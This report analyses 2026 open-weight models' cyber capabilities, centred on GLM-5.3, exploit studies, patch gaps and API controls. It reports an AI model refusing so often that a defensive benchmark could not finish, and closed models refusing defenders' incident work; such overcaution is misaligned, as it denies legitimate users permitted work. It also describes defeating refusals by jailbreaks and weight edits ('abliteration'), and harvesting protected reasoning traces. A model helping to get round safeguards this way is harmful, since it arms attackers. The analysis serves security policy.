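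Cascades may still affect the cyber lag indirectly by helping more developers get close to the open-weight frontier. A company that starts with good public traces can spend its own money on harder tasks and RL, and the best of ten serious attempts will usually beat the best of two. CAISI already saw a growing number of Chinese companies working at the open-weight frontier when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025. It also found that the model improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber work. In 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all released contenders for the strongest open-weight cyber model within a few months.

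### Small models and cheap models

Security researchers often group smaller and cheaper models together, but a model can be cheap to rent and still need a server. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, describes tests by XBOW, a company that builds automated security testing. The "middle class" here includes GLM-5.2 as well as closed models such as Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.5. By August 2026, models of this class could complete most of the moderately complex agentic tasks they had struggled with half a year earlier.

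Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that users can afford to give these models more time, and that they sometimes overtake the expensive models when they have it. Extra time used to help little, because an open-weight model on a long task "would just get lost."

This improvement matters to anyone who pays by the token, but it is little evidence of how well the model would run on consumer hardware. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 with compressed weights, but still ran it on H200, B200 and B300 cards, which Nvidia makes for data centers.

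CyberForge offers better evidence about models that could run on a desktop. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma model would fit on a high-end gaming card at four bits per parameter, and after distillation it came close to GPT-5.4-mini at repairing C and C++ projects. The 12-billion-parameter version remained far behind. A strong desktop may therefore be able to run a model that is useful for repairing known flaws, but neither XBOW's tests nor CyberForge shows such a model getting through a network like The Last Ones.

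### How much of the narrowing came from distillation

AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail, but not how much each cause contributes to the gap. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho asked whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier through means such as distillation and talent. The available numbers rule out only a few simple explanations for the gap.

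Open-weight models can stay close to closed models with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Moonshot must have made up for much of the difference in computing power with more efficient training. It could have done this through distillation from stronger models, but also through better data, network designs or RL. Tech Jack Solutions treats the difference in computing power as the main reason a gap remains.

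If distillation did move the open frontier, the teachers must have included stronger closed models. Anthropic's accusation covered DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, but not Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 provides much of the evidence that the cyber lag narrowed. Z.ai could still have learned from closed models, through other providers or text that was already on the web.

GLM-5.2's uneven scores don't settle the matter either. A model might do better on familiar public tests than on a private one like PortBench because it imitated another company's coding traces, or because it practiced on many similar tasks with RL. Xiaomi's RL on confirmed bugs, for example, gives its model direct practice at security work without copying a teacher model.

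The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far in exploit development. This could happen because closed models refuse to write exploits for most customers, so anyone who collects their answers gets plenty of ordinary coding but few examples of the hardest security work. But in OpenAI's experiment with full reasoning traces, training on coding and defensive work also improved exploitation. A developer could test the explanation by training the same model with and without the closed model's outputs, then comparing the two versions on ExploitBench.

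## GLM-5.3: an open-weight model close to the frontier in coding and cyber work

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. It held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws than the company expected. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 came close to the best closed models in coding and matched them at finding flaws, but was well behind them at exploiting those flaws. The release is the nearest thing to a real test of step 1 of the argument, that an open-weight model reaches the closed frontier in coding.

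### The delayed release

Z.ai wanted the two weeks for security assessments and stronger safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Selected partners got access first. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses the company's former name, lists two universities and six Chinese security firms that helped test the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons.

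The safeguards included training the model to refuse malicious tasks, systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and a "trusted access" program that reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. Only the refusal training stays with the model when someone downloads it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people would modify or use the public weights.

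GLM-5.3's weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic then used simple techniques to get around the model's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favors restricted access, so it has an interest in this comparison. But researchers at Epoch AI encountered no refusals when they later had GLM-5.3 attack a web browser.

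Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, but GLM-5.3 has its own license. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two licenses in *GLM-5.3* and found one real difference. A company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, must first pass a security review by Z.ai. Li Zixuan, a Z.ai executive, described the terms similarly, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Everyone else may use, modify, fine-tune and sell the model. The clause affects the largest cloud companies and hardly anyone who wants to distill GLM-5.3, so step 2 of the argument holds almost as fully as it did for R1.

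### GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash

Reports differ on the size of GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters. Tang Jie, a co-founder, gave 743 billion, according to KrASIA. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives 700 billion, which looks rounded. The first two figures probably differ because only some counts include auxiliary layers. The model uses about 40 billion parameters for each token.

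GLM-5.3-Flash is a different model with 320 billion parameters. Z.ai released its weights a day earlier, on August 27, under the MIT license. Unlike GLM-5.3, it accepts images, and the *GLM-5.3-Flash* card lists it as a separate model type. People who confuse the two tend to combine the larger model's scores with the smaller model's hardware needs.

*we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026) estimates that running Flash at home would take $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. The full GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 GB. Cornelißen lists compressed versions from 801 GB down to 217 GB, the smallest of which loses a good deal of quality. A 467 GB version would just fit into the 512 GB of memory in Apple's largest Mac Studio, which costs a little over €10,000. Neither model fits on one consumer graphics card, since even Flash would need about 160 GB at four bits per parameter.

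### Level at finding flaws, behind at exploiting them

The table shows scores from Z.ai's model card. Terminal Bench and DeepSWE test coding. CyberGym tests whether a model can find a flaw in source code and confirm it by triggering an error. The ExploitGym score is the number of attack-development tasks, out of 869, that a model completed within six hours. The other scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
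|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 72.7 |
| CyberGym | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The fifth column has two names because Z.ai's card labels it "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", while Baptista and Chen attribute its cyber scores to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, and only vetted organizations can use it. Those safeguards would presumably have blocked much of the exploit work, so the cyber scores probably show what the model can do without them.

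Terminal Bench 2.1 no longer separates the leading models. On harder coding tests, GLM-5.3 was close behind the best closed models. It scored 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, compared with 34.6 for the best closed model and 4.6 for GLM-5.2. Proximal, an outside company, ran another test called FrontierSWE and ranked GLM-5.3 second to Fable 5. On the general index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

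These results nearly satisfy step 1. The main reservation is that, in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed much further on a private coding test than on a public one. Proximal's ranking and the Artificial Analysis score make it less likely that GLM-5.3's coding results depend on familiar questions, but a private test like CAISI's would be better evidence.

GLM-5.3 scored 0.7 points higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which is effectively a tie. The gap is about ten of the 1,507 tasks. Z.ai ran the tasks only once, and chance could easily shift either score by a point.

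The gap in exploitation is far too large to be due to chance. Mythos 5 completed almost twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed more than twice as many. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, close to the 57.2 that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, so in exploitation it had roughly caught up with the closed frontier of April but not that of August. The comparison with Mythos Preview is approximate because Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, and Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's.

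The ExploitGym scores also depend on how fast providers serve a model, because Z.ai converted the time limits into tokens at each model's usual speed. GLM-5.3 generates about 115 tokens per second and Kimi K3 about 40, so GLM-5.3 could write nearly three times as much under the same time limit. It is fairer to compare GLM-5.3's two-hour result, which allowed at most 828,000 tokens, with Kimi K3's six-hour result, which allowed at most 864,000. GLM-5.3 still has a clear lead in that comparison, with 105 tasks completed to Kimi K3's 70.

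Outside testers broadly confirmed that GLM-5.3 is strong at cyber work. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI judged it in September to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security research firm Irregular tested longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No openly available model had done better in Irregular's tests, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which could make it less dependable for both attackers and defenders.

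### Whether the cyber skill came from coding

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai had the model practice in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. In one, it received a machine-learning engineer's project and had to find out why a training program had slowed down, fix the problem, and prove that the output hadn't gotten worse.

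Z.ai needed more of these workspaces than its staff could build, so it used AI agents to build many of them. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished project. The RL method trained the model on each attempt as it finished, without waiting for a whole batch, which saves time when some attempts take far longer than others.

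Z.ai called the resulting cyber skill "emergent", meaning that it had grown faster than expected as post-training expanded. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practice cyber tasks. That report makes GLM-5.3 weaker evidence for step 4, that coding ability carries over to security, than it would be if the skill had come from coding practice alone.

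*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* largely reconciles the two accounts. Z.ai deliberately added data and workspaces that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that skill improved as intended. But the company didn't expect the model to get so much better at exploiting them. The article also attributes this gain to the model pursuing "available rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities", so some of the training may have rewarded exploitation directly. If so, Z.ai was surprised by the size of the gain rather than its source.

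Kimi K3 matched GLM-5.3 on both coding tests in the table and on the Artificial Analysis index but scored 22 points lower on ExploitBench, so models that are equally good at coding can differ widely in exploitation ability. Security training is the most likely reason for GLM-5.3's advantage, although the two also have different base models, and Moonshot may have given Kimi K3 some security training too. To determine the cause, Z.ai would have to repeat GLM-5.3's post-training without the security tasks.

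GLM-5.3 thus supports a weaker form of step 4. Practice at finding flaws probably carries over to exploiting them, much as OpenAI's student models learned some exploitation skills from coding and defensive work.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so post-training alone more than doubled the ExploitBench score within about two months of GLM-5.2's release. Another group with enough computing power could try the same kind of post-training on any strong open-weight model. Factual knowledge is harder to add this way. GLM-5.3 answered only 34% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test on which other leading models do much better.

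### How many flaws GLM models found

To show that GLM-5.3's skill extended beyond benchmarks, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including parts of the Linux kernel and Apache software. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

Reports conflict on how serious the flaws were. SC Media describes 1,097 of them as "medium-to-high severity", but noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which draws on the ledger itself, reports that they were rated critical or high. Axios also reports over 1,000 critical and high flaws, but it credits them to Z.ai's GLM models in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have found them all.

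As of August 18, according to noze, the ledger had disclosed only 53 of the flaws. The other 2,383 were under embargo so that maintainers could fix them first. This is normal practice, but it meant that outsiders could check only 2% of the total. One security firm had submitted 56% of the entries, so the total also reflects the work of professionals who directed the models and sorted their findings.

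### Whether a cascade followed

By September 6, nine days after the release, Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3 and 3 fine-tuned ones. People at first mostly made the model easier to run. Compression made it usable on a powerful workstation sooner than distillation could have.

A group called DealignAI published an "abliterated" version of Flash, meaning that it had edited the weights to suppress refusals. By DealignAI's account, the edited model refused none of 320 harmful requests. jyn described the edited model on September 4, eight days after Flash came out. The edit makes Flash's existing skill easier to misuse but doesn't transfer it to another model.

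At least one group, Ebrahimi and colleagues, has used GLM-5.3 as a teacher. Their trajectories covered refactoring rather than security work, so the project doesn't show how much security skill a student could learn from GLM-5.3.

Flash's name and smaller size suggest that Z.ai may have distilled it from GLM-5.3. Flash is a different type of model and can read images, so Z.ai is unlikely to have simply compressed the larger model. But distillation works between different designs, so Z.ai could still have trained Flash on GLM-5.3's output. In either case, GLM-5.3's cyber scores don't apply to Flash.

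The price of the teacher is no great obstacle to a larger attempt. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million tokens that GLM-5.3 writes, $1.40 for new input and $0.26 for text it has recently processed. With the token counts that Shen and colleagues gave for a typical SERA trajectory, the cost would be:

| Part of the trajectory | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text the teacher writes | 7,700 | $0.03 |
| New tool output it reads | 24,000 | $0.03 |
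| Earlier text it rereads | 749,000 | $0.19 |
| Total | | about $0.26 |

Ten thousand such trajectories would cost about $2,600. Security tasks would cost more because they take longer and fail more often, and the builder would also have to prepare environments for them.

Time may limit distillation from GLM-5.3 more than money does. Bespoke Labs published its R1 traces within weeks of R1's release, but trajectories take longer to prepare. The OpenThoughts-Agent dataset of June 2026 still used GLM-4.7 as its teacher, although Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that month. If little distillation appears in the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release, that is therefore weak evidence that no cascade will follow.

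Agents can also do part of the work of training a student model. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can post-train another model, GLM-5.3 scored 39.8 and GLM-5.2 scored 31.7. If this skill keeps improving, small groups will need less expertise to train their own student models.

### Firefox attacks for about $1,000 each

The best evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do outside benchmarks comes from a study for Epoch AI, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). It examines the patch gap, the time between a software maker publishing the code for a security fix and users getting the update. During that time, anyone who reads the fix can learn about a flaw that is still in most users' software.

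GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26, using only information that was public when each version came out. A user could lose files and saved passwords just by visiting a prepared web page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

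The $1,000 covers only the final run, as does the $20 for s1. In total, the group spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of running early tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would have to repeat some of that work, though later attempts could then be cheap. Similar attempts against Google Chrome failed after the group spent about another $100,000.

Ament and colleagues don't consider the Chrome result strong evidence that such attacks are out of reach, because better instructions or a better model might succeed. They mentioned Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, then forthcoming, as a candidate. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had become the best model with downloadable weights, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

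The Firefox result is more worrying than a high CyberGym score because GLM-5.3 defeated the protections of current, widely used software. The task was easier than searching a whole browser, though, because a published fix reveals roughly where the flaw is. The researchers also used the full-size model through a paid API, so the study does not show what a distilled student could do.

They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders. They advise shortening the patch gap by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and by releasing updates faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship weekly updates, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

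### The October disclosures and evidence of misuse

In October 2026, maintainers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert mentions flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and in GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. He thinks the risks of AI in cybersecurity started to become real that month.

Researchers found the PHP flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). This case suggests that open-weight models were not the main source of the wave. SC Media UK reported successful attacks on decoy servers but no mass exploitation as of October 26 (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

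Defenders with closed models found flaws faster than maintainers fixed them. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by November 2 and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. More fixes also mean more patch gaps, which can create openings for anyone who uses GLM-5.3 as Epoch AI did.

The month's largest theft, from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is poor evidence that open weights cause harm. The FBI blamed North Korea. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. He thought the other steps needed no AI.

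Criminals and spies use open tools. In the week of GLM-5.3's announcement, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. The attack happened before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. More than a month after the release, Lambert saw "little public evidence that much has changed". Such evidence would be hard to find in any case, because attackers rarely reveal which model they used, and running a model on private hardware leaves no record with a provider.

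### An acceleration or a step change

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that if such capabilities spread, the consequences "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. On August 17, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3 and warned that open-weight models near the cyber frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

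Lambert treats GLM-5.3 as a test of these warnings. He argued in early autumn that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less fine. Security incidents would have increased, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Since GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and no catastrophe had followed, he thought those who predicted unprecedented harm were probably wrong.

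The comparison is flawed because GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months after Mythos Preview was announced, and defenders had used that time. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for trusted defenders, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before anyone had begun to fix them. A calm September is therefore better evidence about releasing a Mythos-level model after defenders have had a head start than about releasing one without it.

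By October 30 Lambert was less sure. He largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and admitted he was no cyber expert. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability rather than a disaster, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He still expected people to muddle through. He thought the Firefox study partly supported his optimism, because a working exploit is only one stage of an attack, and the attacker still has to get victims to visit the page.

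Brockman, like Lambert, expects an acceleration. Anthropic and OpenAI also differ on whether advanced offensive capabilities are already widely available. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview were now publicly available, and that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. A month later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still described a "defender's window" before advanced offensive capabilities became widely available. GLM-5.3's results are consistent with both descriptions, because it roughly matches the spring's best closed model at exploitation but does not match the models that defenders could use by the time it was released.

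Open weights have helped defenders too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models refused to help. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and Cornelißen points out that a company with its own servers can now check its code with a model of this class without a provider blocking the analysis. Whether these uses outweigh the help to attackers depends largely on how quickly maintainers can turn reports into installed updates, and in October they were falling behind.

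## What API controls still do once a strong open model exists

Now that GLM-5.3's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can do much of the security work that Anthropic reserved for selected defenders in April 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI still vet customers, refuse requests, monitor use and hide reasoning traces. These controls now protect only the skills in which closed models are still ahead, so their value depends on how large that lead is and how defenders use it.

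### Vetted access for defenders

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on April 7 with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners. The partners could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software, but the public had no access. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), explains that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. About 50 organizations took part at first, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that a major attack on most partners' software could affect more than 100 million people.

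OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analyzing malware or checking a patch, though OpenAI still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorized simulated attacks, under stricter verification and account controls. OpenAI also required approved users to have phishing-resistant logins, since anyone who stole a defender's account would get the defender's permissions.

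OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable. Access to a model like this loses most of its value once an equally capable open-weight model exists, because people can remove the open model's refusals themselves.

By November, OpenAI was also offering approved customers a model with stronger cyber skills. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, according to OpenAI. It went first to a few customers in the "Red" tier of OpenAI's Daybreak program, which covers simulated attacks; a "Blue" tier covers defensive work such as reviewing code. Google has a comparable program called Fairwind. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for people who protect essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*.

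### Before and after an open model catches up

| Control | Before an open-weight model reaches a given level | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Reserves that level for approved defenders | Reserves only newer skills, and spares defenders the refusals |
| Refusals and classifiers | Stop people who can't get around them | Stop only people who don't switch to the open model |
| Monitoring and bans | Can expose and interrupt attackers | Miss attackers who run the open model privately |
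| Hidden reasoning traces | Deny competitors the most useful training data | Protect only the traces of more advanced models |

Users could bypass refusals even before open models caught up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every user at once, which isn't possible with an open model because no one can recall published weights.

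Once an open model has caught up, refusals may hurt defenders more than attackers. When SaferAI, another nonprofit, tested several models on cyber tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish the benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused nothing. Defenders without vetted access therefore have a reason to use GLM-5.2, as Hugging Face did after its break-in. Vetting also disadvantages those it excludes, and widening the programs makes them more likely to admit someone who shouldn't have access.

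### Lag and repair time

Suppose defenders get each closed model *L* months before an open-weight model matches it. API controls then cover only the capabilities that closed models gained in the last *L* months, because open-weight models already have the rest.

With a lag of four months, the controls in force in November 2026 covered skills gained since July. The gains over four months can be large. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

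Finding a flaw protects users only if they have installed a fix by month *L*. If repair takes *R* months, defenders have to find the flaw by month *L* − *R*. If they find flaws at a steady rate, the share they fix in time is

$$\frac{L - R}{L}$$

or zero if *R* is longer than *L*.

According to Anthropic, maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. Anthropic then normally waits about 45 days before publishing details, so that users can update, which brings the total repair time to about two months. A slow repair would take about four and a half months if the maintainer took 90 days, the usual limit before publication, and users needed another 45.

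| Lag | Time to find flaws, 2-month repair | Share fixed in time | Time to find flaws, 4.5-month repair | Share fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 50% | none | 0% |
| 7 months | 5 months | 71% | 2.5 months | 36% |
| 12 months | 10 months | 83% | 7.5 months | 63% |

The lag relevant to Glasswing was close to the one in the first row. GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview at exploitation, became available for download 4.7 months after the program began. Allowing two months for repairs, the first partners had 2.7 months to search their software, and those who joined in June had less than one month. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The first one with open weights arrived in less than three months.

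The model also sets no limit on how many reports people can process, which is unrealistic. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted the results for VulnCheck, a security company, after five months. Of 26,153 findings, fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the time people need to check each finding before reporting it. Garrity couldn't reconcile the 202 findings listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger with the 421 on its dashboard. Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic released too little detail to explain why so few flaws had patches.

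Patching was slow even by the higher counts. Maintainers had patched 97 of the disclosed open-source flaws by May 22, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, and Anthropic knew of 629 patches by November 2, an increase of about 100 a month. If users need 45 days to install each patch, this pace would protect them from about 250 flaws with a four-month lag, 550 with a seven-month lag and 1,050 with a twelve-month lag. The twelve-month figure is about a fifth of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had disclosed by November.

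The true figures are probably somewhat better. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and many of the flaws may be less serious than it thought. Among the findings whose ratings Garrity could compare, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Companies also repair their own code faster than volunteers do. In three weeks, business customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

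### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* bases a broader strategy on the same lag. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and served on OpenAI's board until 2023. She disagrees with some people in AI safety who think the only way to prevent catastrophic misuse is to indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading.

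She starts her argument from two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models at any given time, whose training costs keep rising. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular skill, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Once somebody has built a model with that skill, the cost of building another falls quickly. Misuse mostly involves fixed capabilities, so a policy to contain them has to cover more people and hardware each year.

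Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling real nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspections and even military confrontation. Those controls have worked as well as they have because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

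Toner therefore proposes treating the time before a dangerous skill becomes widespread as an "adaptation buffer", during which society prepares for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had earlier urged governments and companies to adapt to AI's capabilities as well as trying to change or restrict them, and Toner's proposal adds a deadline.

She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a skill for a limited time, which API controls do. The other is to forecast the skill earlier. A reliable forecast two months before the closed model appears would turn a four-month buffer into six months. During those extra two months, defenders couldn't yet use the model to search for flaws, but they could train staff, speed up updates and plan how to recover from an attack.

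Toner warns that this may not be enough, because the buffer may be too short, operators of critical infrastructure may find it very hard to change their practices, and new techniques might suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3's gains from post-training alone show how such a sudden improvement could happen. A buffer measured from the scores of published models can therefore shrink without anyone pretraining a new model.

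### Why the controls might become pointless

The case against API controls follows from Toner's distinction. An attacker with a particular job in mind only needs a model that is good enough for it, even if a better closed model exists. If GLM-5.3 is good enough, the attacker can download it, remove its refusals and run it without a provider watching. A closed developer's vetting and refusals then mostly affect people who follow the rules. Uren and Saxe, the security writers who made this argument most directly, expect this situation to become normal.

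Even effective API controls hinder some legitimate users. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that AI companies monitor for misuse with "mixed success" and that stricter measures would probably flag legitimate activity too. API controls can block a penetration tester's account and delay their work, but they don't affect an attacker who runs a private copy of GLM-5.3.

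Schneier thinks the controls on Mythos protected less from the start than people assumed. He rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, restricting it did little to keep that skill from attackers. His objection is weaker for exploitation, where CAISI measured a large lead for Mythos Preview over the closed models publicly available in the spring.

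The conclusion holds for any attack that an open-weight model can already carry out. Supporters of API controls reply that the controls can still prevent other attacks, slow the development of future open models, and hinder attackers who still use closed models.

### The closed frontier keeps moving

Closed models keep gaining skills that open-weight models lack. GPT-6 Cyber is a recent example, and some of its users may soon find flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss. As long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones, vetted defenders can use a newer model than attackers have.

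The lead may persist. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho notes that organizations with a lot of computing power developed many of the most notable AI innovations, including reasoning models. He doubts that developers with less will find new methods much faster. They may still keep up by copying the leaders' discoveries, in which case the lag would remain but not necessarily grow.

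However, a better model doesn't protect a computer until someone installs the fix. Open-weight models also improve, so each month they make more attacks possible on computers that haven't been updated. In Epoch AI's study, GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox by exploiting flaws that already had public fixes. Mozilla's access to a stronger model would not have helped users who hadn't yet received the update.

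OpenAI's *Defense Factory* illustrates the problem with a chart of three curves, which show the capability of frontier models, the capability of widely available models, and the capability defenders have put to use. The defenders' curve stays flat until they adopt continuous, largely automated repair, then rises to meet the frontier curve. OpenAI labels the curves as illustrative, so they are not evidence that defenders will succeed. Repair also takes a lot of work, and OpenAI's recent effort to find and fix flaws across the company involved more than 250 people.

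Toner thinks that using each new model to defend against attackers who have an older one can work to some extent in some cases, but she counts it as only one part of using the buffer. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff gains little from a better model at OpenAI unless somebody turns that model's findings into protection the hospital can install.

### Hidden traces and the next open teacher

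API controls might also lengthen the lag. If open-weight developers improve by learning from closed models, withholding reasoning traces could delay the next strong open teacher and every student that learns from it. OpenAI's experiment suggests the traces are valuable, since a student trained on full traces mostly outscored one trained on summaries. Even a short delay could help. If repairs take two months, lengthening the lag from four months to five would give defenders three months to search instead of two.

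OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on September 30, 2026 that it had disrupted a coordinated effort to collect its models' protected reasoning. Anthropic and Google have also reported large-scale collection of their models' output. People disagree about how much open-weight developers depend on this material.

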